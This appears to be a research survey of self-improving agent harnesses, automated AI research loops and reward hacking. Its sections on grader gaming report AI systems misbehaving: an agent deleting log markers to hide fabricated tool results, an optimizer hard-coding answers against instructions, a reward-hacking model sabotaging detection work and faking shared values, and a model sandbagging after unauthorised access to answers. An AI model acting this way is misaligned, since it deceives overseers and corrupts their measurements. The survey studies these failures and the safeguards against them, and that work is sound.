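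Zhang and colleagues report that a harness developed on Terminal-Bench solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified without further changes. They compare this with 80.8% for a different harness, not with their own starting harness, so it isn't clear how much the search contributed. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 75.5% to 83.2%, but the starting harness ran at the default reasoning effort and the improved one at high effort.

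Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, searched for a harness on five benchmarks at once, so each edit had to suit several kinds of work. The agent started with 49 lines of code and rewrote its own harness five times. The search kept any new version that ran and stayed within a limit on added lines, without using a validation score.

| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Gain, with 95% interval |
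|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, average of three searches | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

These scores are averages over held-out tasks from the five benchmarks. The three searches with GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of one another, so its gain doesn't depend on one lucky run. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse because it shortened the conversation history so severely that the agent lost users' requests. When runs then became longer, Luna wrongly attributed this to pointless repetition and cut the history further. A validation test would probably have rejected these edits.

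Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks that were not used in the search, and the average score rose by 12.5 points. Nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents. The starting harness often crashed there because search results were too long for the model, and cutting them short raised the score from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

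### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different starting harnesses on different tasks, and some had far more test tasks than others.

| Study and test | Starting harness | Test tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Shell tool only | 34 | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues (HarnessCompass), SWE-bench Verified | Shell tool only, reasoning off | 450 | 51.6% → 60.4% |
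| Zhang and colleagues (DarwinX), TerminalWorld | Existing coding agent | 41 | 61.0% → 68.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues (DarwinX), WebArena-Infinity | Coding agent with browser access | 1,260 | 43.5% → 93.0% |
| Xu, five benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 lines, no limit on output | 29 to 100 per benchmark | 55.7% → 60.6% |

Some of the conflict is only apparent. AHE gained nothing on 34 held-out tasks and 3.1 points on 450, and both results are compatible with a true gain of a few points. Wang and colleagues also used a harder test than the others, checking whether the search beats using the same computation for more attempts. The other studies in the table mostly compare the new harness with the old one or with other harnesses, without giving the old one extra attempts. A harness can do better in those comparisons and still not beat the old one given extra attempts.

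How each team separated its test tasks also matters. HarnessCompass's 450 test tasks come from the same benchmark as its search tasks, so its gain could include benchmark-wide shortcuts, even though the method bans task-specific ones. Zhu and colleagues' own implementation of the method scored 64.0% on OfficeQA's test tasks, compared with 68.0% for the starting harness. The intervals overlap widely, but the ban didn't guarantee a gain. The artificial search tasks for WebArena-Infinity are a stronger safeguard, although they involved the same ten applications as the test tasks.

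The condition of the starting harness probably explains more of the difference in gains than any other factor. The largest gains on new tasks came from repairing faults that had little to do with any one task, such as output too long for the model or clumsy control of a browser. Terminal-Bench needs little more than a shell, so a search has fewer such faults to fix there. A developer can therefore roughly estimate what a search might gain by counting how many of the current agent's failures are crashes, timeouts or missing files. In Xu's study, almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. The count can miss other improvements, though, since more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from runs that had previously finished with a wrong answer.

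## When the agent learns to game the score

A gain that holds up on hundreds of new tasks can still come from exploiting flaws in the grader, because the same grader scores the new tasks. The agent can also get worse at something nobody measured while its score improves. If the login agent's score rises from 60% to 80% after several rounds, at least three different agents could have produced that rise.

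The first agent has overfitted. It has learned how this project stores passwords, but it still scores 60% on bugs from other projects, so new tasks reveal the problem. The second exploits a faulty grader. It scores 80% on other projects too, but only 60% of its patches work when a programmer checks them by hand. A second grader would reveal this. The third does fix 80% of the bugs everywhere, but it has stopped updating the documentation, which the project requires and no test checks. Only someone who looks at the documentation will notice.

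| | In weight training | In harness editing |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Many updates on the same tasks reinforce whatever worked on them | The optimizer writes an answer or a task-specific rule into a prompt, skill or tool |
| Exploiting the grader | A rollout that gets past the grader by accident earns a reward, so its actions become likelier | The optimizer finds the fault in a trace or score and writes an edit that uses it on every run |
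| Neglecting what isn't scored | Nothing in the reward holds the behaviour in place, so it drifts or gives way to something that pays | An edit drops an unscored requirement, or leads the model to ignore it |

An agent can find an exploit by accident, and training can then reinforce it. Suppose 1% of rollouts trigger a fault that always gives a reward of 1, while honest rollouts succeed 20% of the time. If each round of training reproduces the mix of strategies among the rewarded rollouts, the odds of the exploit grow fivefold per round. Its share of rollouts rises from 1% to about 5% after one round and 56% after three.

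### Answers and exploits written into the harness

Henry Pan's *What 1k Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents* (May 2026) describes about a thousand attempts to have one model improve the harness around another on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The optimizer wrote task-specific answers into the harness even though its instructions told it not to. Early experiments used only four or five tasks each, so adding the answer to one failed task could raise the score by 20 points or more. Later experiments used 12 to 14 tasks and repeated them, which cut the gain from one such answer to about seven or eight points. Pan concluded that a model can propose a useful one-time change, but that it is hard to get changes to build on each other without human supervision. This is one engineer's account of his own system, not a controlled study, but it shows that telling a model not to overfit is an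 unreliable way to prevent overfitting when the acceptance rule rewards it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that exploited its grader. The system's agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, for example to run tests, and made up the output. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix this and scored each agent with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, against explicit instructions. It still invented tool results, but the detector could no longer find them. The researchers could see what had happened because the system keeps every version of its code.

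Prompts can exploit a grader too. Singhal and colleagues had a separate model look for prompts that gamed the evaluation criteria without really meeting them. For a set of difficult instructions, the model flagged 86% of the prompts written by TextGrad and 37% of those written by their own method, PrefPO. The two methods had similar success rates, 84.5% for TextGrad and 82.4% for PrefPO, so the difference didn't show in the scores. But the flags are a model's judgments, and only a preliminary human evaluation supports them.

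In all these cases, someone can find and delete the offending text, though an edit can look harmless until it triggers a particular fault in the grader.

### Habits trained into the weights

A habit learned through training isn't written down anywhere, so researchers have to vary the model's situation and watch how its behaviour changes. They can easily miss a habit that only appears in situations they didn't try. In the experiments with a deliberately bad reward, optimized prompts often spelled out the strategy for gaming it, while trained models rarely mentioned it.

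Open training data helps a little. Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models, reports that the company Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. The examples were stored pairs of better and worse answers, used for preference training. Outsiders can't do the same for a model whose training data is secret.

A habit of exploiting graders may also spread to other behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this in four steps.

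1. They started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a selection of Anthropic's real coding environments.
3. The model learned to cheat in them, as expected.
4. They tested it in situations that had nothing to do with earning a coding reward.

The model went on to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' values. When the team had it work on the study's own code, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage work on detecting reward hacking. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

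One remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. That misbehaviour therefore seems to come less from the cheating itself than from the model learning to do something it takes to be forbidden. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites later work in which this remedy still left some undesirable behaviour.

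The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model information about how to cheat beforehand. It does show that an exploit can do more harm than producing a few false passes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* likewise reports that learned exploits carry over to new tasks, help models find further exploits faster, and can pass to other models trained on their output.

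### What training may teach about graders

A model could earn high rewards by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which is called *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent, but identically when it is perfect, so in that case neither the reward nor a larger set of training tasks can distinguish them.

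Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then attempted the same coding task, which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. If the model ignores graders, its beliefs about them should make little difference to what it does.

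The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that didn't include safety training.

| Share of rollouts that broke the promise | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 rollouts, so chance can't explain the growth in the difference. The late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time even before reading any documents, so the main effect came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

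A second experiment used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities, the model's sensitivity changed little, so it hadn't simply become easier to influence. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

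Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models can recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. A model that seeks reward can therefore look well behaved in such a test.

The finding may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a single model family, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that training on checkable rewards doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. Training also differed in many ways between o3 and Olmo 3, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

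Varied training is one possible explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

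Training on more varied environments may favor reward-seeking over narrower tricks. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 rollouts, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 1,000 rollouts if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 rollouts if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards may help in every environment, so it can be reinforced in all 10,000 rollouts however many environments there are. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. But honest competence also works across environments, and neither argument shows that reward-seeking must win out over it. Varied tasks are still the usual remedy for overfitting, so adding them may reduce overfitting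 while making reward-seeking more likely.

### Requirements that nobody scores

A prompt usually contains requirements that the score doesn't measure, such as citing sources or keeping answers short. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether optimizers break these requirements. They set their hypotheses and tests before the main runs, then ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times on each of three tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the executor.

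The clearest effects were on HotpotQA. The initial prompt required the model to return only a single JSON object, cite paragraphs from the supplied text, answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text wasn't sufficient, and use at most 20 words for the answer. The only feedback the optimizers received was a score for correct answers. Ordinary code checked the other requirements. If it couldn't find a JSON object, it counted all the content requirements as broken.

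All three optimizers did damage by the rules set in advance. On HotpotQA, the share of responses with invalid citations rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, and the share breaking the length rule rose by 14 to 46. But the violations rose and fell together from run to run, which made Han and Kim suspect a single cause. They traced the increase to the 200-token output limit. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before giving the JSON object, and many responses hit the limit before reaching it. Of 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were responses with no readable answer, and every unreadable response was exactly 200 tokens long.

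They then tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA, average of three runs | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Change in citation violations, 200 tokens | – | +22.3 points | +41.6 points | +10.7 points |
| Correct answers, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
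| No readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Change in citation violations, 1,024 tokens | – | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

With the longer limit, the damage to citations and answer length disappeared. But 26% to 62% of responses broke one requirement by putting reasoning before the JSON object, up from 3% under the initial prompt. A program that expects only JSON will reject these answers, though they are usable if the program skips the reasoning. The new prompt still contained the requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases, so searching it for missing instructions would not have revealed the problem.

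This shows the risk of counting violations without reading some of them, but it doesn't prove that unscored requirements are safe. The study used one executor, short searches and few runs, and could have missed changes smaller than about 15 points. On SQuAD 2.0, another set of questions, an unscored requirement improved slightly as the model got better at recognising questions it couldn't answer.

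Weight training can neglect qualities that no prompt mentions, such as whether a model's written reasoning is readable. In long reinforcement learning runs, this reasoning sometimes turns into odd or seemingly meaningless language, even as the model's answers improve. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that a reward for correct answers places no limit on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In the paper's experiments, the drift appeared when models learned tasks that the starting model couldn't do. The paper also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. A developer who wants readable reasoning may therefore have to accept a lower score on the hardest tasks.

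### Safety drift in agents that keep learning

A score for completed tasks also leaves out whether an agent refuses harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow as they gain experience. After a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B built up a memory of its past work, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Nobody had rewarded it for accepting such requests, but a memory full of completed jobs may make an agent more likely to complete the next one.

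Shao and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent that learns from past ratings that refunds please customers, and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. This agent is exploiting its grader, since the ratings were meant to measure good service. The coding agent has a different problem. Its score doesn't cover refusals, so a better measure of finished code wouldn't help. It needs a separate test of refusals, repeated as its memory grows.

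### Separate graders and hidden checks

The agent shouldn't be able to change anything its grader relies on. Making the tests read-only isn't enough if the agent still writes the records the grader reads. Recording tool use outside the agent's own code would have prevented the particular exploit in the Darwin Gödel Machine case. The agent shouldn't be able to read the grader either. Højmark and colleagues show one model adding irrelevant code to its work because a grading file in its workspace checked for that code.

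Separation can also mean limiting what a judge sees. PrefPO's judge sees the outputs but never the prompts, so a prompt can't win by describing good work. This may partly explain PrefPO's lower rate of gaming, which is still high at 37%, but PrefPO differs from TextGrad in other ways too.

How an agent games its reward also depends on the form of the judgement. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward was a score for how worrying the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. It learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established when the reward was instead a yes-or-no verdict on models with a planted behaviour.

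Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Half of the models in each training batch had nothing planted in them, because otherwise the auditor would raise too many false alarms. After three passes through the training data, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its investigations also became more realistic, with their realism score rising from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward didn't target realism. Comparisons don't always prevent gaming, since the robotics agent that altered its simulator also won most of its comparisons.

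A hidden check measures the real goal without affecting the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts about its answers to mathematics problems. At each of 100 steps, the researchers also compared 256 answers with the answer key, but gave the result zero weight in training. Accuracy rose during training, and training on the judge's reward beat training on a random reward by 4.0 points, so the model was learning mathematics and not just how to please the judge. If the reward had risen while accuracy stayed flat, the researchers would have known to stop training.

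The check also can't be used to choose between versions, or it becomes another target for optimization, as a reused test set does. It also helps to attack the grader before training starts, as in RSI Bench's entry checks.

Looking for unusually high scores won't reliably catch cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The access log would have been better evidence of cheating than the score.

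### Reviewing changes and scoring side requirements

Reviewing a harness means reading each edit before later edits build on it and asking whether it would make sense for a task outside the search set. HarnessCompass applies the same test automatically by banning task-specific edits, and the ban accounted for most of the method's gain on new tasks. A reviewer can get some idea of how much each suspected shortcut matters by removing it and measuring the score again, as in Harness-Delta Attribution.

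When an update changes the weights, developers can read the model's written reasoning, but this doesn't reveal all reward-seeking. In tests designed to reveal it, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed 39% to 42% of their final actions at the grader. If the language of the reasoning drifts, reading it will reveal even less. Behavioural tests such as the contrasting documents don't depend on what the model writes about its motives, but each one covers only the preferences and situations its designers chose.

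The remaining safeguard is to put the neglected requirement into the score. Han and Kim tried this in two simple ways. The first rejected any new prompt that increased violations of any requirement on the validation tasks. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates, which eliminated the whole gain in accuracy. In three runs, even the initial prompt failed this test by one or two items when they compared it with itself, so a rule like this needs a margin for chance.

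The second gave a score of zero to any answer that broke a requirement. With GEPA, the share of responses in the exact JSON format rose from 19% to 74%, while accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. TextGrad lost 14 points of accuracy for a smaller gain in format compliance. MIPROv2 kept the initial prompt, which started with a score near zero because its answers broke the format rule on more than 90% of items.

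A weighted sum avoids such an abrupt penalty but requires someone to set the exchange rate. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes training for Indian languages with the reward

R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep,

where R_task is the share of instructions that the answer follows, R_lang is the share of its words in the right script, and R_rep penalises repetition. An answer that follows all four instructions in the wrong script scores 1.0. One that follows three of the four in the right script scores 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, so training favours it. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.3, training would favour the first. The formula also leaves new gaps, because an answer in the right script can still be wrong, and the language term covers only the final answer and not the reasoning before it.

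Listing every requirement this way is impossible for an agent that does many kinds of work. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, instead rewarded general traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of computation, theirs did better on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks of good behaviour, including some outside the subjects used in training. The gains also persisted despite attempts to provoke bad behaviour. But a reward-seeking model might also do well on many of these benchmarks, so the result would be more convincing alongside a test that changes what the model believes its grader wants.

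## Where the loop stops improving

Even with a sound grader, the score eventually stops rising. The agent may have reached its limit, but the search can also get stuck because of a lucky score. If 20 harnesses each have a true success rate of 50%, the best of them will score about 63% on 50 tasks, and that score becomes the record. A new harness with a true rate of 55% then has only about a one-in-eight chance of beating the record, so the search will probably reject a real five-point improvement. Rerunning the record holder takes 50 rollouts and usually shows that its score was too high.

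A rising best score can also mislead. If every candidate has a true success rate of 50%, the best score still rises by chance, from about 63% after 20 candidates to 65% after 40 and 67% after 80. Running the current agent and the agent from several rounds ago on the same new tasks is a safer way to check for improvement.

### Finding the cause

If the reruns confirm that progress has stopped, there are five likely causes.

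| Cause | Test | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No headroom | Have a person or a stronger agent attempt the tasks that still fail | Find harder tasks, or stop |
| No successes to learn from | Attempt each failing task many more times | Add easier tasks, hints or partial credit |
| Scores too noisy to rank candidates | Score the same candidates twice and compare the rankings | Test fewer candidates more often |
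| Executor can't use the changes | Check in the traces whether it followed them, then try the same harness with a stronger model | Put the rule into code, train the weights or change the model |
| Evaluation costs too much | Compare the price of another round with the value of its likely gain | Find a cheaper test, or stop |

An agent often has less room to improve than the gap between its score and 100%. If it fails 10 of 50 tasks, but six of those have tests that reject correct work, it can reach at most 88%, a gain of eight points rather than 20. Some loops get close to their ceiling. Anthropic describes a group of research agents that closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. More rounds could add almost nothing on that measure.

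An agent that fails a task many times in a row may still be able to solve it. After 64 straight failures, its success rate is probably below 5%, but it takes about 300 to conclude that the rate is probably below 1%. A task with a 1% success rate is still useful to a developer who can run enough rollouts.

### What 3,000 rollouts can tell

Testing 20 candidates on 50 tasks, with three runs each, takes 20 × 50 × 3 = 3,000 rollouts. At $2 per rollout, they cost $6,000. If each rollout takes half an hour, they take 1,500 hours one at a time, or 30 hours with 50 running at once.

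A score from 150 rollouts is noisy. If the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, the standard error is √(0.25/150), or 4.1 points. Suppose one candidate is five points better than the current agent and the other 19 are no better. The better candidate will get the highest score only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 16,000 rollouts in total.

Spending the same budget unevenly helps. The search can run all 20 candidates once (1,000 rollouts), keep the best five and run those eight more times (2,000 rollouts). If it chooses the winner by the later runs, it picks the good candidate about 40% of the time. Most failures happen in the first stage, which drops the good candidate half the time.

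The expected gain is then 40% of five points, or two points. If each extra success is worth $10, the gain is worth 20 cents per task, and the agent has to do 30,000 tasks before the search pays for itself. If each rollout cost one cent, the agent would need to do only 150 tasks.

In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), agents also tried to build cheaper substitutes for expensive benchmarks by selecting or writing tasks and graders. The evaluator that was cheapest to run agreed best with the full benchmarks on which of two models was better. But a sample of public tasks designed by people was still strongly competitive, and some of the agents' evaluators cut answers short or let a few questions dominate the score.

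### When the task is to improve AI

Agents have up to 12 hours on an H100 processor for each of RSI Bench's 45 tasks. Yi and Gosai report that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the theoretical best, and that Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks, which concern the first and largest stage of a model's training.

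These figures average how much of the gap between the baseline and the theoretical best an agent closed on each task, so 29.7% doesn't mean that an agent can do 29.7% of AI research. An agent that closed 90% of the gap on a third of the tasks and none on the others would score 30%. The theoretical best, such as 100% accuracy or zero loss, may also be unattainable. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.0, the lowest attainable loss is 2.4, and an agent reaches 2.8. It scores 100 × 0.2/3.0, or about 7, although it has closed a third of the attainable gap. If the pre-training tasks are scored this way, the 6.2% is low partly because it is measured against a loss of zero.

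Yi and Gosai also found faults in how the agents worked, including stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and looking for shortcuts. But working longer doesn't guarantee a better result. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents had 144 hours to train the same base model further. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

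Models look better when compared with human experts than with perfection. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model chose the experiments, and a separate, fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computation than the best expert to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores have kept doubling only every 14.6 months. Newer models therefore need much less computation to reach expert level, but how far they surpass it is growing more slowly.

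#### Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple loop called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, then runs it for a fixed time, typically five minutes. If the model gets better at predicting text it wasn't trained on, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old script. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

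That last result matters most, because lucky edits wouldn't speed up a different model. But the loop covers only a small part of AI development. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can take charge of the whole process, notes that autoresearch allows changes only within one training script.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches more widely. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and a database keeps good and varied programs for later rounds to build on. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. It also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Speeding up one component typically has a much smaller effect on the total, because the rest of the system still takes as long as before.

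AlphaEvolve's successors have tried to get more from each test. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles after trying only about 150 programs. TTT-Discover added weight training and beat AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős problem, but only in the fifth decimal place. When a result is already that close to the best possible, a better search can improve it only slightly.

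### Automated alignment researchers

Similar loops can make models safer if a benchmark measures the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model.

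1. An agent reads earlier results and proposes a training method.
2. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions.
3. The method trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate evaluator scores the model on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly fallen.
5. The result goes on a leaderboard that all five agents can read. The loop ends after 48 hours or when progress stops.

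The score is the geometric mean of the gaps closed, so neglecting any one benchmark lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%.

The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten problems, the top method also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

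The sycophancy agents tried 221 methods, and 98% of them used the same basic approach. This lack of variety may explain the low score, but the evidence is mixed. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the benchmark scores were as good or better. In open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, the winning novel method for sycophancy did worse, but the novel method for power-seeking did much better.

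The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers, who had up to eight hours each, couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. The experiment is good evidence that searching with feedback beats a single attempt without it. It is weaker evidence about who has better ideas, although starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

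A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting may be the easiest way to raise a noisy score when real improvements become hard to find, so a growing number of resubmissions is another sign of a plateau.

### Work without a reliable score

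All these loops depend on a measurement that somebody has already built. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that progress will be slow when a fault appears only after days of work. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running.

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models had to choose the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, which is about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs, so even the lowest score, about 41%, doesn't show that a model prefers bad research.

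The human standard is also uncertain. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. After discussion, agreement reached 68% on judgements they were highly confident about, and the benchmark keeps pairs with a large difference in score. The labels also record what researchers preferred, which may not be what would have worked. The models had no such discussion, but some of their errors look fixable, since swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

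TASTE and TasteVal test different parts of research judgement, so their results only seem to conflict on whether models have it. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and every experiment returns a result. In TASTE, models have to choose a problem and plan with no result to learn from. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

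If people can't reliably recognise good research either, adding more agents may make things worse, because a loop that rewards convincing work will also produce more mistakes that look convincing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them.

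### Does each round help the next?

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether an agent is also getting better at improving. Suppose an agent gains two points in the first round. After ten rounds, its total gain is 20 points if every gain is the same size, 32 if each is 10% larger than the last, and 9 if each is 20% smaller. After three rounds, though, the totals are 6.0, 6.6 and 4.9, which are too close to distinguish with a standard error of four points.

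The shape of the improvement curve can't show whether the improver is getting better, because the remaining problems usually get harder. If each round makes the improver 10% more productive but the next gain 20% harder to find, gains shrink by about 8% per round even though the improver keeps getting better. Finding out requires the direct comparison of old and new improvers described earlier, which few studies have made. The strongest positive result is from *Hyperagents*, but the evolved improvers' advantage had mostly disappeared after 200 rounds. In the VERSE experiments, letting the optimizer revise its own methods helped in some settings and not in others.

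There is also some evidence that one generation of models can help build the next. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and made Gemini's training 1% faster, which is a real but weak feedback loop. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the data closed 65% of the gap on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The search optimized for that audit, while Anthropic's training had many other aims, so the two figures aren't equally hard to achieve. No one tested whether the resulting model was a better researcher.

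Most benchmarks in this area don't have the updated agent take over the research. According to *RSI-Env* (2026), one earlier system lets agents change both weights and harnesses, but its published experiments leave out this step. Another runs three sessions in a row that pass on code and notes, with the same model and harness each time. Those sessions can show that work accumulates, but they can't show whether an agent has become a better researcher. *RSI-Env* has the updated model and harness continue the research, in some settings without any benchmark feedback. Even then, the original agent should continue from the same code and notes as a control, because good notes could make either agent more productive.
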